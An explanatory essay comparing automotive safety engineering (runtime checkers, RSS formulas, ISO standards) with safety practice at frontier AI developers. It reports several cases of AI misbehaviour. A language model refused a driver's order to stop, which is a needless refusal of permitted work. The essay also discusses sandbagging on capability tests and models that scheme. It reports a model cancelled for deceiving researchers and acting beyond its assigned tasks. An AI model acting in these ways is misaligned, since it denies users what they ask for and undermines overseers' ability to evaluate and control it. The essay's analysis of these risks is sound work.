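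The practical disagreement is therefore more about whether a separate system checks the network than about end-to-end training. Nvidia and Waymo describe such a checker. Tesla's first-quarter update describes better training, sharper perception in poor visibility and up to 20% less delay, but doesn't mention a checker. In a supervised car, the driver does the checking, and the Tempe crash showed how badly a person can do it.

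### A simple checker for a complicated driver

The checker is a version of the monitor/actuator pair that Koopman and Wagner suggested in 2016. It works in a short cycle:

1. The network proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker takes the positions and speeds of nearby objects and calculates whether the path keeps a safe distance from each of them.
3. If it does, the car follows the path.
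4. If it doesn't, the checker substitutes a simpler action, usually braking.

The arrangement appeals to safety engineers because ISO 26262 lets them divide a safety requirement between two redundant, sufficiently independent elements. One permitted division gives the full ASIL D to one element and leaves the other under ordinary quality management. Engineers can assign the ASIL D to the checker, and developers can then retrain the network as often as they like, provided the checker can catch every dangerous path.

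Nvidia's products follow this pattern. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* describes an operating system built to meet ASIL D, with rule-based functions that monitor AI models and limit their behaviour. The strict requirements apply to the software around the model, where engineers know how to meet them.

### Mobileye's safe distance

A checker needs a definition of a safe path. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the best-known one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye. RSS turns five rules of careful driving into mathematics: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can without causing another.

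For two cars in one lane, the first rule gives a minimum gap of

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$, while the rear car keeps accelerating at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, the weakest braking that the rule allows it. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The gap must then be at least 40 metres.

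The proof that this is enough works by induction. The gap must become unsafe before the rear car can hit the front one. At that moment, by the definition of the gap, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop. It brakes until the gap is safe again or it comes to a halt, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks. The checker stays simple even in heavy traffic, because a car can do this calculation separately for each of the other cars and obey the strictest result.

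Such a calculation is small enough to verify formally. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the lengthwise rules in a theorem prover, proved that they prevent collisions, and derived Python code to which the proof also applies.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but the proof doesn't rule out other drivers crashing into it. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, has nowhere to go. The guarantee also depends on the assumed numbers, and it no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², perhaps because it hits something. The safest assumption would be that the front car can stop instantly, but then the gap in the example grows to 65 metres, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep filling it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which would make the trade-off between safety and traffic flow a public decision.

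### When the checker relies on the same eyes

RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If the perception software overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, the calculated gap in the example shrinks from 40 metres to 35. If the software misses a pedestrian, the checker calculates no gap for them and approves a path straight through them.

Uber's car in Tempe had this kind of problem. An RSS checker working from the software's wrong predictions of Elaine Herzberg's path would probably have approved the car's path until it was too late to stop. Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, had separate sensors and software. It avoided the collision in most of the later simulations.

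Invented numbers show how much a shared object list matters. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours and the checker stops 999 of every 1,000 such paths. One gets through every million hours. Now suppose that 5% of the dangerous paths arise because the perception software missed somebody, and that the checker uses the same list of objects. It stops none of those, so dangerous paths get through at a rate of about

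$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{5}{100}=\frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

an hour, fifty times as often. A perfect proof of the checker's arithmetic would not improve this figure. The division of ASIL D would also be invalid, because it requires the two elements to be sufficiently independent.

Mobileye's answer in 2017 was redundant sensing, with at least two independent subsystems each able to detect any object. The target was one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers, and Mobileye argued that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. The arithmetic is plausible. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a failure puts each subsystem's rate below 3 in 100,000 hours, and multiplying two such rates gives roughly one in a billion. But the same multiplication failed for the driverless shuttle in the UL 4600 example, where a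 parked lorry hid the pedestrian from both sensors. The fourth RSS rule helps with the lorry, because it makes the car slow down where it can't see, but it doesn't help if both subsystems have trouble detecting a pedestrian in a dark coat.

Nvidia says its classical stack adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, which this problem calls for. Waymo's arrangement is harder to judge. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, yet the model that generates the car's paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation". *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), also from Waymo, adds that the layer is "AI-based", although it enforces hard limits from physics and traffic law. Neither post explains how much the layer depends on the main model's perception.

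Waymo has a good reason to want a checker that does more than apply a distance formula. In one of its examples, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear. RSS would let the car drive past, but a sensible driver would turn around. A checker that recognises such danger has to interpret scenes, so engineers need to verify it by the same uncertain methods they use for the network.

### Looking for units inside the network

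ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't repeat the 2017 advice against end-to-end networks. It isn't limited to particular AI methods or vehicle functions, and its introduction includes AI used as a safety mechanism, so it covers both end-to-end driving networks and AI-based checkers.

Annex F addresses the old objection directly, covering how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks. It is about three pages long and is informative, meaning it contains advice but no requirements.

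A unit is useful to an assessor only if it keeps its function when the developers retrain the network. Nvidia's 2016 network has no obvious unit of this kind. Waymo's model is easier to assess because its object list has the same meaning in every version. Engineers can require the list to include every pedestrian within 50 metres and check this after each retraining.

Even so, a correct list doesn't prove that the car will drive correctly. The parts of Waymo's model also exchange embeddings, long rows of numbers whose meaning the model learns in training, and the path may depend on these as well as on the list. Engineers can test the list to check that the model detected a pedestrian, but they need a separate test to check that the path accounts for the pedestrian.

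### Thirty commands to a language model

Language models add a different problem because carmakers usually buy them ready-made. In June 2026, researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover published *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, which tests four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program for controlling a car by voice. Speech recognition software transcribes the driver's words, the language model chooses a command based on the transcript, and Talk2Drive passes the command to the vehicle.

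The researchers spoke 30 commands to each model through a laptop, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park. They measured the delay and compared each choice with that of a simple program that looks for keywords.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Same choice as the keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
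| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

At 20 metres per second, a car travels 37 metres during the shortest average delay. Using that delay as the response time increases the safe gap in the RSS example from 40 metres to 85. Waymo also finds models that combine images and language too slow for real-time control. It uses such a model to give the driving software hints about unusual scenes, such as the burning vehicle, and leaves immediate reactions to faster components.

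The researchers stress that the last column is a poor measure of correctness. For example, the keyword program answered "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, and all four models gave the same answer. The individual errors are more informative. When the speech software transcribed none of "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 received an empty text and chose a lane change to the left. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", while the other three models stopped.

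This was one refusal in 120 spoken commands, from the oldest model in the test. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, and they say that 30 commands per model are too few to generalise from. Even if a model had handled all 30 correctly, this would have shown only that its failure rate is probably below one in ten. The commands were also read aloud separately for each model, so differences in transcription affected the comparison. Newer or smaller models may well be faster, which would shorten the delays but have less effect on the questions about assurance.

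### Upstream and downstream

The study distinguishes the upstream AI company, which trains a general model for many uses, from the downstream carmaker, which builds the model into a vehicle and has to show that the result is safe there. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a team should trace its training data to safety requirements, but the carmaker didn't choose the data and usually can't inspect it. The carmaker can compare models before buying, test them in the vehicle, write instructions for them and monitor their output. The instructions are a weak safeguard because they rely on the same model whose failures they are meant to prevent.

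They treat the refusal to stop as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as behaviour that agrees with human values and "with the expected human intent of the system". The company that trains a chatbot decides whether to make it refuse doubtful requests. An unnecessary refusal does little harm in a conversation but can be dangerous in a car. The study finds that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subject thinly. The document lists five suggested methods: adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, specifying values, robustness testing and reward modelling, which means training a model on human judgements of its answers. A carmaker can do most of these itself, but reward modelling is expensive and generally a job for the company that trains the model.

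The criticism is fair, but the refusal is not the best argument for it. "The car must begin to stop within one second of the driver's order" is an ordinary, testable requirement, and a few lines of code could carry out the order without using the model. Value alignment becomes difficult when a driver asks for more speed in fog, because the driver's intent then conflicts with other people's safety. Longer guidance would be useful for such conflicts.

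### Is the wording or the evidence at fault?

Some of the difficulty comes from the standards' wording. ISO 26262 still assumes stable software units, and three pages of advice don't replace that assumption. The rules on training data are also a poor fit for a model from an outside supplier. But developers of end-to-end systems can already write a safety case within the existing documents. Nvidia bases its own on ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has assessed the safety management planning for Nvidia's Level 4 system. That assessment covers how Nvidia intends to work and doesn't include a failure rate for the network.

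The larger gap is in the evidence. Even with a better definition of a software unit, an assessor wouldn't know how often a network and its checker miss the same pedestrian, or how often a language model fails to stop when ordered to. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence for its complete system on the streets where it operates, but it doesn't show how much the checking layer contributes, so another company can't use it to justify a similar design. Developers could publish how often their checkers intervene and how many approved paths they later found to be dangerous.

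Some of the industry's research starts from the same view. The University of Warwick and Wayve are working together on a project called DriveSafeAI. Siddartha Khastgir, Warwick's head of safe autonomy, told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that its purpose includes "generating the scientific evidence" for future standards and international regulations on AI safety.

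## Did the developers of frontier AI models adopt safety engineering?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A single model may answer a pupil's question, write software and run long tasks on a company's computers. Its developer has no equivalent of ISO 26262 to follow. Since 2016 the field has adopted parts of safety engineering, mainly the safety case, but hardly any of its numerical limits on harm.

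### Two papers from 2016

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applied a general engineering definition, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Engineers can calculate the expected harm from a risk because they know the probabilities, but under epistemic uncertainty they don't know the probabilities, because they lack knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain.

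Training minimises the average error, which deals only with risk. The average is a poor guide under distribution shift, or if a doctor will use the model on only a handful of patients. Varshney therefore separated uses like medical diagnosis and prison sentencing from uses like choosing how much to compress a video, where a good average is enough. For the serious uses, Varshney matched four engineering strategies with methods from machine learning:

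| Strategy | Engineering example | Machine learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | A model people can read, using only causes as inputs |
| Safety reserve | A structure that can bear more than its planned load | Low error in the worst plausible conditions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and leaves the case to a person |
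| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Guidance for users, and code and data open to audit |

For the safety reserve, the developer looks for a model $h$ that keeps

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

small. Here $\theta$ stands for whatever the developer doesn't know, such as the true mix of patients. $R(h,\theta)$ is the model's expected error under those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest error that a developer who knew $\theta$ could reach.

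A model that is able to decline to answer can still be confident about cases unlike anything in its training data. It usually declines when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers, but the position of that boundary means little where there are no training examples. SMIRK's second network, which looks for unfamiliar images, was an attempt to solve this problem.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour from a poorly designed system, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going round it, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It can't ask people about every object it might throw away. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and methods it learned in an office might be dangerous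 in a factory. These accidents can all happen without a broken part, so they resemble the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 later defined.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" praised researchers in the older field of safety engineering who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that this work had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. The paper proposed experiments for each problem it described, but did not use hazard ratings or integrity levels. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, later co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief executive.

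### A safety case for something a model can't do

Safety cases for frontier models became a research subject in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute added them to its research agenda that year, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an example with the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Their template is an inability argument, meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability even without any safeguards. (Other kinds of argument rely on safeguards that restrain a capable model, or on the model's consistently good behaviour.) The capability here is helping people attack computer systems, and the argument has four steps:

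1. The developer divides cyberattacks into known and novel kinds.
2. For the known kinds, the developer lists who might attack what, and how. In the main example, someone with technical knowledge but no expertise in security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. The developer replaces the real attack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a prepared computer system.
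4. Testers check whether the model raises the non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If it doesn't, the claim stands.

The template differs from automotive practice on most of the points a safety engineer would check:

| | Automotive practice | The template |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | An operational design domain, such as SMIRK's rural road in clear daylight | Left for the developer to specify |
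| Hazard analysis | Rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability | Lists possible attacks and tests at least the easiest |
| Tolerable risk | An ASIL for each hazard, or a criterion such as one crash in so many kilometres | "No unacceptable cyber risk", without a number |
| Independent assessment | Compulsory for an ASIL D product | Recommended as supporting evidence |
| Monitoring after release | The manufacturer looks for incidents and resolves them | The developer looks for novel attacks, revises the safety case, and can take the model offline |

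The two are closest on monitoring, but the template depends on it much more. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so monitoring and the planned response are the only protection against them. Goemans and colleagues say this may fail because harm could spread before anyone notices, and because a company has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. A developer also cannot recall a model once its files are public. Feakins and colleagues add that this branch of the template goes straight from the claim to the evidence, without arguing why the evidence is enough.

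A template has to leave the context of use open, but a real safety case may not narrow it much either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument for a widely released system that many users can interact with in an open-ended way. The developer of such a general-purpose model has excluded almost no conditions of use, whereas SMIRK's engineers could limit themselves to two hazards because they had excluded junctions, darkness and other traffic.

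Another difference is that ISO 26262 puts the hazard analysis before the design, while safety cases for frontier models mostly justify the release of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where engineers rely on careful decisions throughout development and would never treat a lack of crashes in tests as sufficient evidence of safety. For a frontier model, such decisions might include changing the training so that the model learns less about weapons. Goemans and colleagues agree that earlier decisions matter but limit their template to deployment.

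*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also calls it surprising that an inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, didn't start from a list of hazards. The paper's fuller safety case adds the missing risk pathways and controls for them.

### What does a low score prove?

In the template's main branch, the whole argument about the model depends on its benchmark scores. Expert opinion and trials with human participants help to justify the choice of exercises and the pass mark.

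Here a low score counts in favour of safety, whereas for a pedestrian detector a high score does. A low score can be hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor instructions or tools, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers following the template are therefore expected to try hard to make the model succeed, for instance by training it further on similar tasks, and to let outsiders review the records. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be tempted to pick exercises its model does badly on, and that a hostile state may have better training data than the testers.

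The statistics are also less favourable than for cars. Suppose a model solves none of 40 exercises. By the rule of three, its success rate on similar exercises could still be as high as 7.5%. If it is really 5%, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries 50 similar targets has a

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 92\%$$

chance of breaking into at least one. These numbers are invented, and real targets may be much harder than exercises. But an attacker can ignore the failures, so a success rate that looks low on a benchmark may still be dangerous.

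In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a separate claim about sandbagging, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Inability arguments also stop applying as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

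### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has substantially changed the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel with safety integrity levels (SILs), except that industry standards define SILs, while each AI company defines its own levels.

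Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", because if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause alone.

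Carmakers largely avoid this dilemma because type approval holds their competitors to the same minimum. Anthropic wants a similar system, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate.

For now, Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports and a roadmap of public safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. Its thresholds are mostly qualitative. Under one, if a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make such weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold for automated research is partly numerical, since a model crosses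 it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But that number measures capability and doesn't limit harm.

The Risk Report of August 2026 looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended goals, rests on eight numbered claims with verdicts such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". A safety engineer would first examine the claim that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Some of the evidence is experience with earlier models, which raises the same problem as counting the miles a robotaxi drove before an update, although the report also uses tests of the current models.

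The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is not independent in the sense of ISO 26262. Anthropic has separate arrangements for outside reviewers, and since April 2026 a trust that helps govern the company has had to approve their selection. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators inside the company who have "employee-like access". These evaluators could watch a model's development as well as its final tests, which would partly address the complaint about timing.

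### Two decisions not to release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

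Safety engineers would recognise this as a release requirement that worked, at some cost to the company. OpenAI stopped this model because of how it behaved, which also shows why inability arguments are no longer enough. An assessor would still want to know what the requirement was, who set it, and whether they set it before the tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) notes in *AI #195*. Without a published requirement, an outsider can't judge whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed the requirement.

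Anthropic went further on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Like OpenAI's decision, the pause was voluntary.

### What three states require

State laws have made some of the voluntary practices compulsory, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California and New York. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarises what the two laws require. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish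 their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315 adds the independent check that the other two laws lack. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Their value will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they judge a company against the framework it wrote for itself, a good result will reveal as little about failure rates as Mobileye's certificate for emergency braking does.

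### Can anyone assess a model without knowing its use?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks much of this borrows the language of safety engineering without its substance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call it "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They object mainly that safety depends on context. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. A model's score on general puzzles therefore can't show that it is fit to select military targets, the kind of use that most concerns them.

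They also object to how the meaning of "safety case" has changed. Traditionally, a risk analysis sets a target and the safety case shows that the system meets it, but they found that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set the target. They also care about who sets the target. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power, and who thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. AI companies both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

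Khlaaf and Myers West use SILs as an example of a numerical claim. At SIL 1, a protective function that acts only when needed fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, which reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. Feakins and colleagues mention one result from AI research in this form. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a new training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That tenfold reduction would barely reach SIL 1, but it isn't a SIL because the percentages come from test situations that researchers chose, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in use.

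Developers and AI safety researchers reply that some dangers come with the model however it is used. Someone who steals a model, or who wants its help making a weapon, will ignore its documented purpose, so even a perfect hazard analysis of a customer-service chatbot could miss both threats. An inability argument, which holds that the model can't help with an attack, applies to every product that uses the model. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and that calling it a safety hazard blurs the distinction between the methods for dealing with misuse and those for dealing with safety hazards.

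One argument against numerical targets is that frontier models have no failure history from which to set a failure rate. Goemans and colleagues put their threshold in words because a number would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that nobody can yet achieve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that parts of software safety engineering apply to AI, but does not accept that they are enough by themselves. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some research that also aims to prevent harm.

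Khlaaf's objection is hard to answer where the use is known. A company that puts a model in a car or a weapon needs a hazard analysis for that product, whatever the developer has shown about the model in general. The objection is less convincing against tests for dangerous capabilities, which address what people could do with a model if they ignore its intended use. ISO 26262 also partly solves the problem for suppliers who don't know which car their part will go into. The supplier writes down the conditions it assumes, and the carmaker checks whether they hold. AI developers could do the same for the main uses of their models.

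The lack of a failure history should also matter less with time. The incident reports that California and New York require could become a first record of failures, as crash reports did for robotaxis. Calculating failure rates would also require developers to publish how much people use their models.
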